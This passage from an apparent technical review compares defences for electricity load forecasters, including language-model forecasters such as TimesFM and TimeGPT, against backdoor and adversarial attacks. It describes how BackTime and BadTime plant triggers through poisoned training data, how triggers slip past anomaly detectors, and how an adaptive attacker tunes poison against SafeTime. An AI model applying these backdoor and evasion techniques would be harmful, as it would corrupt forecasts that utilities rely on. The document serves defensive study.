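They do not compare the successor directly with ILID, but a rough comparison is possible. On the Romanian data with TimesFM, ILID made no mistakes, which corresponds to an F1 score of 1.00. The successor, which was trained on examples of DGA, scored at most 0.79 with the same dataset and attack. On the Illinois data, ILID's error rates correspond to an F1 of 0.98. The successor reached 0.94 on a larger set of American regions.

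The two studies used different versions of TimesFM, different histories and possibly different perturbation sizes, so the figures don't prove that ILID is better. They do suggest that the comparison should have included the simpler method, especially since a utility can set it up without having seen an attack.

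## Cleaning defences against backdoored forecasters

Most attacks on forecasters exploit a weakness the model already has, but a backdoor attacker creates one by corrupting the model during training. A chosen pattern in the input history, called the trigger, then produces a forecast that the attacker has also chosen. Ordinary poisoning of load data distorts everyday forecasts, whereas a backdoored model forecasts normally until the trigger appears, so a utility that checks its MAE on clean data sees nothing wrong. To activate the backdoor, the attacker needs no queries or gradients, only a way to write the trigger into the data.

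### How a trigger works and what a filter does to it

BackTime, an attack that Lin and colleagues published in 2024, plants the backdoor through the training data. It overwrites a few readings with the trigger and the readings after them with a target pattern, which starts from the last genuine value. A forecaster trained on enough of these passages learns to predict the target pattern after the trigger. Training examples overlap, so if each has 96 input readings and 48 output readings, all or part of a passage of 10 altered readings appears in 153 of them.

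Suppose the utility's forecaster extends the last hour's change, ŷ₁ = 2x₉₆ − x₉₅, but a backdoor adds 100 MW whenever the last three hourly changes are +10, −10 and +10 MW. If demand is flat at 1,000 MW, the attacker only has to raise x₉₄ and x₉₆ by 10 MW each to get a forecast of 1,120 MW. Without the backdoor, the same altered inputs would give 1,020 MW.

A filter can stop the attack without removing this perturbation. Averaging each reading with the two before it turns the three changes into +3.3, 0 and +3.3 MW, so the backdoor is not triggered and the forecast is 1,010 MW. A real network would probably also respond to patterns close to the trigger, so a slight distortion might not be enough. If the utility had smoothed its training data in the same way, the forecaster would have learned the smoothed trigger instead.

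A slow trigger survives smoothing more easily. If the backdoor responds to three rises of 10 MW in a row, the attacker can start the climb two hours earlier, so that the smoothed series still contains those three rises. A good trigger has to look normal but also be rare, because demand may climb like this on an ordinary morning, and the backdoor would then spoil clean forecasts and expose the attack.

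### BadTime against two anomaly detectors

An attacker can meet both conditions by spreading the trigger over several series, each of which looks ordinary by itself. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this to a victim who outsources training to a platform that the attacker controls. The attack finds the stretch of training data that most resembles the target pattern and copies what two influential series did shortly before it as a starting trigger. It then alternates between adjusting the trigger and adjusting the forecaster. In the main experiments, the trigger replaces 14 of the 96 readings in each of the two series.

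Two penalties are meant to keep the trigger inconspicuous. One applies to values outside the series' past range, the other to jumps of more than 0.8 between neighbouring readings. If the 0.8 is in standard deviations, as is usual for these datasets, the second penalty is loose. For a utility whose demand swings 200 MW above and below its mean every day, jumps of up to 113 MW between hourly readings would go unpenalised, about twice the steepest hourly change in the daily wave. The trigger's normal appearance probably owes more to the real data it starts from.

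The attack worked well on forecasts of 96 steps. Averaged over 42 combinations of forecaster and dataset, the MAE between the triggered forecast and the attacker's target was 0.288, while the error on clean data rose by only 0.7%. BackTime, which Lin and colleagues designed for forecasts of 12 steps, had an MAE of 0.673, barely closer to the target than the 0.725 of clean models that received no trigger.

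Xiang and colleagues then tested whether two anomaly detectors, trained on clean data, could spot the triggers. USAD rebuilds each stretch of data with a pair of autoencoders and scores it by how much the rebuilt versions differ from the original. GDN learns which sensors are related, predicts each sensor's next reading from the others, and scores a time step by its largest prediction error relative to that sensor's usual error.

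The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), followed by the share of attacked data caught at an FRR of 5%, both averaged over six forecasters. A detector that flagged data at random would have an AUC of 0.5 and catch 5%.

| Data | USAD, BackTime | USAD, BadTime | GDN, BackTime | GDN, BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.638 / 9.8% | 0.505 / 5.2% | 0.597 / 5.4% | 0.502 / 5.0% |
| ETTh2 | 0.701 / 8.5% | 0.482 / 4.5% | 0.801 / 5.8% | 0.543 / 4.8% |
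| ETTm1 | 0.630 / 10.8% | 0.581 / 8.0% | 0.643 / 12.7% | 0.509 / 5.1% |
| ETTm2 | 0.434 / 4.8% | 0.440 / 4.9% | 0.641 / 2.9% | 0.632 / 4.3% |
| Weather | 0.541 / 6.1% | 0.539 / 6.0% | 0.577 / 4.8% | 0.555 / 4.9% |
| Exchange rates | 0.456 / 0.0% | 0.487 / 5.6% | 0.585 / 0.0% | 0.514 / 5.8% |

Against BadTime, both detectors did little better than chance. They ranked BackTime's data as more suspicious on several datasets, but still caught at most 12.7% of it. On ETTh2, GDN had an AUC of 0.801 but caught only 5.8%, at an FRR that would give an hourly forecaster 438 false alarms a year.

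The detection results for the two attacks are not directly comparable because the detectors were tested on different kinds of input. For BadTime they checked only inputs containing the trigger, whereas for BackTime they checked whole test series altered by the attack's injection procedure. If that procedure also inserted the target patterns, as it does in training, the BackTime series contained more tampered data to detect.

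As a control, Xiang and colleagues shifted the same readings by three standard deviations, which would be about 420 MW for the utility. USAD caught between 21% and 57% of these shifts. GDN caught nearly all of them on two datasets but only 4% on exchange rates. The detectors therefore respond to gross tampering, but they miss so much of it that they are a weak test of how well the triggers are hidden.

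A victim who still has clean training data can try to repair the model instead. Across three datasets, fine-tuning on 5% of that data cut the backdoor's effect by 18% to 52%. Fine-tuning on half of it cut the effect by 86% to 95%, but this means the victim redoes much of the training that the platform was supposed to do.

### Defences borrowed from classification

USAD and GDN look only at the data. Other detectors look for the backdoor's influence by disturbing the input or the model and watching the output. Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TIMEGUARD*, adapted thirteen defences from classification to forecasting, three of which screen inputs at the time of the forecast:

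- STRIP blends the incoming history with 100 clean ones and makes a forecast from each blend. In a classifier, a trigger tends to force the same label every time. The adapted version flags histories whose forecasts vary unusually little.
- TeCo corrupts the history with noise, gaps, shuffled stretches and moving averages, each at four strengths. It flags histories for which some kinds of corruption change the forecast much more than others do.
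- IBD-PSC leaves the history alone and rescales some of the network's parameters. It flags histories whose forecasts hardly change. This requires access to the model, so a customer of TimeGPT could not use it.

The next table shows their AUC, averaged over four backdoor attacks and three forecasters. Forecasting 200 traffic histories took 2.5 seconds without a detector.

| Detector | Traffic | Weather | ETTm1 | Time for 200 traffic histories |
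|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.506 | 0.462 | 0.474 | 278 s |
| TeCo | 0.509 | 0.513 | 0.574 | 38 s |
| IBD-PSC | 0.417 | 0.399 | 0.456 | 10 s |

None of these defences is usable. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the attacker altering only some of the series (30% by default), so that the rest behave normally and dilute the signs of an attack. STRIP, for instance, averages its score over all the series.

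STRIP probably also fails because BackTime adds its target pattern to the last value before the trigger, and blending changes that value. The forecasts then differ in level even when the backdoor fires every time, and STRIP treats such variation as a sign of a clean history.

The averages also hide some cases where the scores separate triggered from clean inputs well, but in the wrong direction. For a fixed random trigger in the weather data, IBD-PSC had an AUC of 0.047 on the SimpleTM forecaster. Reversing its scores would have given 0.953. On TimesNet, the AUC for the same attack was 0.573, so reversing the scores would have made the detector worse than chance. A defender without known examples of triggered histories can't tell whether high or low scores indicate a trigger.

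These tests used histories of only 12 readings. TeCo's longest moving average covers nine of them, so it flattens a clean history almost as much as a triggered one. TeCo might work better on longer histories.

One of the ten training-time defences, PDB, also transforms every input. The defender plants a second, harmless backdoor during training, stamps its trigger on each incoming history, and subtracts the known effect from the forecast. The adapted version assumed the defender knew the length of the attacker's trigger, and performed much worse without that knowledge. Part of the benefit may come from the defender's trigger covering the attacker's.

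Nguyen and colleagues' defence, TimeGuard, trains on only the examples in each series that it classifies as reliable. It starts with examples that a model forecasting backwards in time can reproduce and that don't closely resemble many others, as repeated copies of a planted pattern would. It then expands this set to half the data. The table shows how well training-time defences work against BackTime on the traffic data.

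| Defence | MAE on clean histories | MAE between triggered forecast and attacker's target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 18.9 | 18.2 |
| Fine-pruning | 18.7 | 19.7 |
| PDB | 19.0 | 22.4 |
| TimeGuard | 18.0 | 39.3 |

A high number in the last column means that the forecast was far from the attacker's target, but not necessarily close to the true values. When the attacker adapted BackTime to TimeGuard's two checks, TimeGuard's result fell from 39.3 to 30.6, still well above PDB's result against the ordinary attack.

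### Screening the training data

A trigger can take almost any form, but the forecaster learns the attacker's forecast only if the training data contain it. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, build a defence called SafeTime on this constraint. For a forecaster trained to minimise squared error, they show that

triggered forecast − natural forecast = average of Δ after the trigger

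where Δ is the change that the attacker made to the values following a trigger. The attacker can vary Δ from one occasion to the next, but if it averages to zero after every triggered history, there is no backdoor.

If an attacker plants a 100 MW rise a hundred times and hides it under random variation of 50 MW, averaging the hundred passages reveals the rise with an error of about 5 MW. The defender doesn't know where the passages are, so SafeTime collects movements that are unusual for their time of day and tests whether the same shape recurs. It compares each movement with the same hours on other days, because a normal evening peak also recurs.

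SafeTime then replaces all the training targets of a suspicious series with estimates from trusted series. The histories keep the attacker's triggers, so this is in effect adversarial training, in which the forecaster learns that ordinary values follow a trigger.

Obioma and colleagues used five datasets and six forecasters in their tests. The table shows how often a triggered forecast was closer to the attacker's target than to the truth. TDBA is a newer attack that can delay the target pattern. Randomised smoothing cleans the input by repeatedly adding noise to it and averaging the resulting forecasts.

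| Defence | Attack success, BackTime | Attack success, TDBA | Change in clean MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 54.0% | |
| Randomised smoothing | 77.6% | 53.7% | +1.4% / +1.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the untrusted data | 78.3% | 54.5% | +2.9% / +3.8% |
| TimeGuard | 31.1% | 55.1% | +3.9% / +6.2% |
| SafeTime | 13.8% | 32.0% | −8.0% / −3.9% |
| None, and no trigger in the input | 15.1% | 35.5% | |

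Randomised smoothing barely affected either attack. Obioma and colleagues used the strongest setting that kept the forecast error within 5% of the undefended model's, measured on held-back training data. A utility would face much the same limit, and the model can evidently still detect the trigger through noise that mild. A moving average distorts a trigger differently, so this result does not show how well one would work.

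SafeTime reduced both attacks' success rates below the rate at which forecasts land near the target by accident. It found 2,759 of 2,765 attacked series and wrongly flagged 124 others. Despite its strong result in the earlier comparison, TimeGuard did not lower TDBA's success rate, and BackTime still succeeded 69% of the time on the weather data.

On clean data, SafeTime flagged 16 of 1,177 series. These false flags make the forecaster train on estimates instead of real values, which raised the average error by at most 0.22% on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, weather, SafeTime flagged eight of the 21 series, and the error rose by 4.4% on average and by 37% for one forecaster. In the worst case, another backdoor attack on the weather data and nine false flags together tripled the clean error, from 10.1 to 30.3.

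The method also needs related series from which to rebuild a suspicious one. A utility that records only its total demand has none.

### An attacker who runs the defence first

Obioma and colleagues gave their adaptive attacker SafeTime's code, its settings and the exact training series. The attacker could run the detector on each candidate, see which series it flagged, and change the planted targets in those series for up to six rounds. SafeTime still found 351 of the 352 attacked series. In the main tests, the trigger raised the attack's success rate by 61 to 95 percentage points before the defence and by at most 1.5 points after it.

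The attacker succeeded once, on the electricity data, where SafeTime never flagged one particular series of the 96 attacked. The attacker restored the other 95 and kept the backdoor in that one. The trigger then raised the attack's success by 54 to 57 points without the defence and by 50 to 56 points with it. Obioma and colleagues point out that the attacker had to give up 95 series to achieve this. The detector also determined which series kept the backdoor. But one series is enough if a utility happens to base its purchases on it.

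This is a far stronger test than those applied to USAD and GDN, though trying 70 candidate poisons is not an exhaustive search. SafeTime also needs access to the data before training, so it cannot protect a utility that downloads a finished model, or one whose training platform adds the poison itself, as in BadTime.

### Unusual histories and harmful ones

USAD and GDN score how unusual the data are, so an attacker can evade any such detector by building the perturbation from real data. With a sound forecaster, this evasion usually limits the attack, because ordinary-looking histories mostly lead to ordinary forecasts. A backdoor removes that limit, because the attacker chooses during training which forecast an ordinary-looking pattern will produce.

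Dilution affects detectors of every kind of attack. If a detector averages 100 independent scores and tampering raises two of them by three standard deviations, the average rises by only 0.06 of a single score's standard deviation, which is less than its normal variation of 0.1. Scoring each series separately avoids dilution but creates 100 chances of a false alarm.

A trigger can also make some attacks on individual forecasts succeed without a backdoor. On models trained on clean data, BackTime's trigger raised the success rate by 11.5 points and TDBA's by 20.7. The rise for TDBA was slightly larger than on the poisoned models, so its trigger seems to work largely as an ordinary perturbation, and removing the poison from the training data does not fix that weakness.

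The ILID detector, which compares forecasts from odd and even hours, could miss a backdoor because splitting the history can break up the trigger. In the example with changes of +10, −10 and +10 MW, the two halves give forecasts of 1,000 and 1,010 MW, close enough for the detector to accept the history, while the full history gives 1,120 MW. Comparing each half's forecast with the full forecast would reveal a gap of at least 110 MW.

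## What cleaning costs compared with adversarial training

Liu and colleagues recommend filters and detectors for language-model forecasters partly because adversarial training requires so much computation. They expect that retrofitting a model like TimeGPT would often take months of computation, and they call filters and detectors computationally efficient, but they did not measure the computation required by either approach. A fair comparison has to include the computation a utility needs once before deployment, the computation it needs for each forecast, and the accuracy it loses when nobody is attacking.

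### Why attack steps multiply the cost of training

In an ordinary training update, the forecaster runs on a batch of histories, and one gradient shows how to adjust its parameters. Adversarial training first has to find a damaging perturbation, usually with PGD. Each of its K steps moves the histories, so the next step needs a new gradient. The parameter update then needs one more:

gradients per update = K + 1

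Adversarial training computes one gradient for each attack step and one more to update the model, so ten attack steps mean 11 gradients instead of one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives this formula as a minimum, because adversarial training may also need more passes through the data. According to *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), it can take close to 100 times as long to converge as ordinary training.

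An adversarial training update with K attack steps can take slightly less than K + 1 times the compute of an ordinary update, because an attack step needs the gradient only for the input, not the parameters. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) counts the operations for an image classifier, using one forward run of the network as the unit. An ordinary update takes three units and an attack step takes two. Ten attack steps take 20 units, and the final update, whose loss needs more computation than usual, brings the total to about 27, nine times as many as an ordinary update.

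Some methods avoid most of this extra computation. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) cites a seven-step training run that took about four days on one graphics card. By the K + 1 rule, ordinary training would have taken about half a day. The "free" method uses the same backward run to update both the parameters and the perturbation. It trains on each batch several times in a row and makes correspondingly fewer passes through the data, so it takes hardly more computation than ordinary training. The method was designed for image classifiers and may not protect a forecaster.

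The same ratio adds far more time when a model is already slow to train. A factor of 11 would turn ten minutes of training into just under two hours for a utility's own network, and a month on a computing cluster into 11 months for a large forecaster. *FreeLB* (2019), a paper on language models, already called a tenfold increase catastrophic for the largest models of its time.

### Training a forecaster that the utility only rents

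TimeGPT customers have no access to the model's parameters or gradients, so they cannot run the K + 1 procedure. Ma and colleagues say that users cannot retrain or modify commercial forecasters at all.

That claim is too strong for TimeGPT. Nixtla, the company that runs it, lets customers fine-tune the model through the same online service. The customer submits a series and chooses a number of training steps, and the service adjusts the model to reduce its forecasting error on that series. A utility could in principle submit data it had altered in advance. But if the service cuts its training examples from one continuous series, the same reading is part of the history in one example and the correct answer in another, so altering the histories would also teach the model some wrong answers.

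The utility could also try to build its own attacks by querying the model, but this would be expensive. Each complete gradient estimate takes 97 calls, so ten attack steps take 970. At $99 for 10,000 calls, that costs about $9.60 for one history and $9,600 for a thousand. Each round of fine-tuning would also change the model and make the attacks out of date.

### What the cleaning defences cost at each forecast

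Adversarial training adds no work to each forecast, because the utility runs the trained model as before. Cleaning defences add some work to every forecast, but unlike adversarial training, most need little or no preparation.

| Defence | Before deployment | Extra work at each forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Three-point moving average | None | About 300 arithmetic operations |
| ILID with three subsamples | Forecasts for about 100 clean histories | 3 forecasts |
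| Randomised smoothing with 100 noisy copies | Sometimes, training on noisy histories | 99 forecasts |
| Diffusion purification | Training a second network | Dozens of runs of that network |
| Adversarial training with ten attack steps | 9 to 11 times the ordinary cost per update | None |

The moving average adds almost no computation. A forecaster with 200 million parameters, the size of the TimesFM model that Zhang and colleagues attacked, performs at least 400 million operations for one forecast, more than a million times as many as the moving average.

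Unlike the other cleaning defences, diffusion purification could easily take more compute than adversarial training if the utility's forecaster is small. The utility has to train a second network, which may then have to run dozens of times per forecast.

ILID, the detector that compares forecasts from shortened histories, needs extra calls to the forecasting model. Nixtla's *TimeGPT Subscription Plans and Pricing* lists the $99 plan that Ma and colleagues used, at about 1 cent a call. Making a forecast and checking it with three subsamples takes four calls, or about 4 cents. Setting the threshold on 100 clean histories takes another 300 calls, or about $3.

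Because the plan has a flat monthly price, a small utility might pay nothing extra for the checks. Hourly forecasts of one series use about 730 calls a month, or 2,920 with the checks, and both fit within the plan's 10,000. However, the checks reduce the number of series the plan can cover from 13 to three. A larger plan, at $399 for 100,000 calls, lowers the price of a checked forecast to 1.6 cents. These prices are probably out of date, because Nixtla's newer page, *TimeGPT Subscription Plans*, lists only enterprise contracts and gives no public price.

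### Adversarial training for small load forecasters

Tang and colleagues reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by skipping the search for the worst perturbation, which removes all K attack steps. Instead, they altered the training data once, before the first update, using the scaling, ramping and random attack templates. Their forecaster was also tiny by current standards, with one hidden layer of 50 units. It used a week of hourly readings to predict the next day's average load and took about 16 milliseconds to produce one output.

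A single training run takes relatively little compute, but to choose an attack template and its strength, Tang and colleagues trained a separate network for each setting, and their tables alone list 75 settings. They kept only those with a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) below 10% on clean data.

Without adversarial training, the network had a clean MAPE of 7.6%, compared with 9.7% to 9.8% for the three selected adversarially trained versions. If demand averages 1,000 MW, the typical error on days without an attack grows from 76 to about 98 MW. Stronger adversarial training would have reduced accuracy much more. Doubling the two newest readings in the training histories gave a clean MAPE of 9.8%, but doubling the eight newest gave 20.7%. The network presumably learned to rely less on recent readings, which are also the most useful ones.

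Tang and colleagues plot the errors under attack but don't give the numbers. The adversarially trained networks did better than the ordinary network when the attack was strong and slightly worse when it was weak. Training on one template also helped against the other two, and the three versions performed about equally well when their errors on clean inputs were similar.

Whether the training is worth a penalty of 22 MW a day depends on how often attacks happen. Lowering the MAPE under attack by 20 percentage points, for example, would justify the penalty only if the utility were attacked at least about one day in ten. Tang and colleagues suggest that it is better to use the hardened forecaster only when a detector raises an alarm. With a false rejection rate of 3.9%, the average penalty on clean days would fall from 22 MW to less than 1 MW. But any attack the detector misses would reach the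 ordinary forecaster.

In *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, Xu and Teng (2023) kept the search for the worst case. Their attacker blocks some of the weather data the forecaster uses, and the operator fills the gaps with zeros or averages. Because the network is small and made of simple pieces, an optimisation program can find the most damaging set of gaps exactly, whereas PGD would only approximate it.

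Even an exact search is practical for a network this small. With about 32,000 examples, the search took half an hour per pass through the data. Running it in parallel cut that to 1.7 minutes, or a little over four hours for 150 passes. The clean test MAPE rose from 6.07% to between 6.88% and 6.95%, while the shift that the attack caused in the forecast generally fell by more than half.

A moving average can reduce accuracy just as much when demand is climbing, but a detector usually reduces it less. If the utility's usual error is 76 MW and the backup forecast for flagged histories has twice that error, an FRR of 3.9% adds only 3 MW to the average error on clean data.

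### Data augmentation and layer-wise hardening

Krishan and colleagues compared two ways of hardening recurrent networks. Data augmentation adds attacked copies of the training examples to the dataset. Layer-wise hardening runs the forward and backward passes twice per update and perturbs the gradients in each layer before the second run, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Both methods prepare the network for FGSM or BIM attacks.

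The table shows the root mean squared error in forecasting household electricity use and the remaining life of hard disks. The ranges for the undefended network cover five attack sizes.

| Data and attack | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | Augmentation, clean | Augmentation, attacked | Layer-wise hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, FGSM | 0.076 | 0.117–0.375 | 0.076 | 0.085 | 0.097–0.098 |
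| Electricity, BIM | 0.076 | 0.129–0.458 | 0.080 | 0.095 | 0.099–0.101 |
| Hard disks, FGSM | 0.072 | 0.124–0.298 | 0.021 | 0.031 | 0.142–0.146 |
| Hard disks, BIM | 0.072 | 0.134–0.361 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.046–0.093 |

Augmentation worked better throughout and reduced clean accuracy by at most 5% on the electricity data. On the hard-disk data, layer-wise hardening performed worse than no defence against the smallest FGSM attack.

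With augmentation, the error on clean hard-disk data fell by 71% to 82%, which is more than robustness alone explains. The original network had probably not finished learning, and the extra examples gave it more training. If so, some of the 94.81% drop in error that Krishan and colleagues credit to their defences came from ordinary training on more clean data.

### Randomised smoothing against min-max training

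*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct comparison between an input-side defence and adversarial training. Its forecaster, DeepVAR, predicts ten related series together and gives a range of possible values for each. The attacker tries to spoil the forecast of one or two target series but may alter only the others.

Randomised smoothing averages the forecasts from many noisy copies of the history:

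g(x) = average over noise ε of f(x + ε)

A small perturbation should matter less once the noise is larger than it. In the experiments, the noise was typically 10% of each reading.

In min-max training, a second model learns to generate the perturbations, so the utility trains that model instead of running a K-step search for each batch. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the forecaster stays fixed while the attacking model learns to do as much damage as possible. In the second, the attacking model stays fixed while the forecaster learns to predict well despite the perturbations.

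The next table gives the weighted quantile loss, which scores the whole range of predicted values; lower is better. The attacks altered up to nine other series and changed each value by up to half the largest reading in the history (for example, 600 MW if demand peaks at 1,200 MW). The deterministic attack picks the series with the largest changes found by PGD, while the probabilistic attack draws series at random from a learned distribution. Data augmentation here means training on noisy histories without smoothing afterwards.

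| Data | Attack | No defence | Data augmentation | Randomised smoothing | Min-max training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | None | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| | Deterministic | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| | Probabilistic | 0.408 | 0.354 | 0.338 | 0.191 |
| Electricity | None | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| | Deterministic | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| | Probabilistic | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |
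| Taxi rides | None | 1.214 | 1.214 | 1.257 | 1.045 |
| | Deterministic | 2.561 | 2.553 | 2.542 | 2.237 |
| | Probabilistic | 2.482 | 2.116 | 2.240 | 1.492 |
| Wikipedia views | None | 0.165 | 0.087 | 0.080 | 0.233 |
| | Deterministic | 0.628 | 0.436 | 0.445 | 0.219 |
| | Probabilistic | 0.846 | 0.514 | 0.275 | 0.291 |

Min-max training protected better than smoothing in seven of the eight attacked cases, often by a wide margin. Smoothing was competitive against weaker attacks. When the deterministic attack altered only one series, smoothing had the lower loss on every dataset except taxi rides.

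Each defence lowered the loss on clean data for three of the four datasets, although defences usually raise it. This was probably because training on altered data kept the forecaster from fitting its training set too closely. On the remaining datasets, smoothing raised the loss by 4% for taxi rides, and min-max training raised it by 42% for Wikipedia views.

Smoothing looks even weaker when the averaging is separated from the training. Liu, Park and colleagues trained both the smoothed and the augmented forecasters on noisy histories, so the two differ only in the averaging at forecast time. That averaging lowered the loss in four of the eight attacked cases and raised it in the other four. It helped a lot against the probabilistic attack on Wikipedia views, but otherwise most of the protection seems to have come from the training. A customer who added smoothing to a rented forecaster would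 get only the averaging, at 100 calls or about $1 per forecast.

The ranking of the defences also depends on the error measure. Under the deterministic attack on the electricity dataset, min-max training had an average percentage error of 125%, compared with 101% for no defence and 100% for smoothing, but it had the best quantile loss. Results also varied so much between forecasts that the small differences on this dataset mean little.

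Smoothing does come with a mathematical guarantee that min-max training lacks. For d series and noise of size σ, the probability that the smoothed forecast stays below any given value changes by at most

(√d / σ) · ‖δ‖

where ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. For the utility's single series, changing all 96 readings by 20 MW gives ‖δ‖ = 196 MW. With 20 MW of noise, the bound is 9.8. A probability can never change by more than 1, so the guarantee is empty until the noise exceeds 196 MW, about as much as demand itself swings in a day.

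All these attacks used the forecaster's gradients, and an attacker without access to them would probably do less damage. When Liu, Park and colleagues crafted a perturbation on a single-series forecaster and transferred it to an undefended DeepVAR, it added only a third as much loss as a direct attack. They did not test either defence against such a transfer.

### Model size, access and the number of forecasts

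Efficiency is a weak argument for cleaning when a utility trains its own small forecaster. Adversarial training takes minutes or hours, and in the tests on multivariate forecasts it usually protected better than smoothing. Cleaning can even use more computation if the utility makes enough forecasts. With Xu and Teng's 32,000 examples and 150 passes, and assuming ten PGD steps, the attack steps would take as much computation as 96 million forecasts. At three extra forecasts an hour, ILID would need more than 3,600 years to use that much for a single series, but less than two days for a million smart meters.

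It is harder to judge whether adversarial training is practical for large open forecasters. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work, and Liu and colleagues only estimate that it would take months of computation, so the main argument against it is that K attack steps multiply the number of gradient computations by K + 1. This is less of an obstacle when the utility only fine-tunes the model. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Time-LLM on 10% of each dataset. With ten attack steps, one adversarial pass over that 10% would take about as many gradient computations as one ordinary pass over the full data, although each gradient must still be computed through the whole language model.

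A forecaster's size is also a poor guide to how much protection it needs. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were usually more vulnerable to PGD, but size had no consistent effect under black-box attacks. A utility that is mainly worried about attackers with query access could therefore choose a smaller forecaster, which takes less computation to harden, without clearly increasing its risk.

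The claim that cleaning is more efficient than adversarial training is almost automatically true for a rented forecaster, because the customer can clean inputs for a few cents but cannot run the standard form of adversarial training. Neither approach removes every attack without unacceptable drawbacks. A constant shift still gets past a moving average and ILID, and a forecaster trained to ignore it would also ignore a real rise of the same size.
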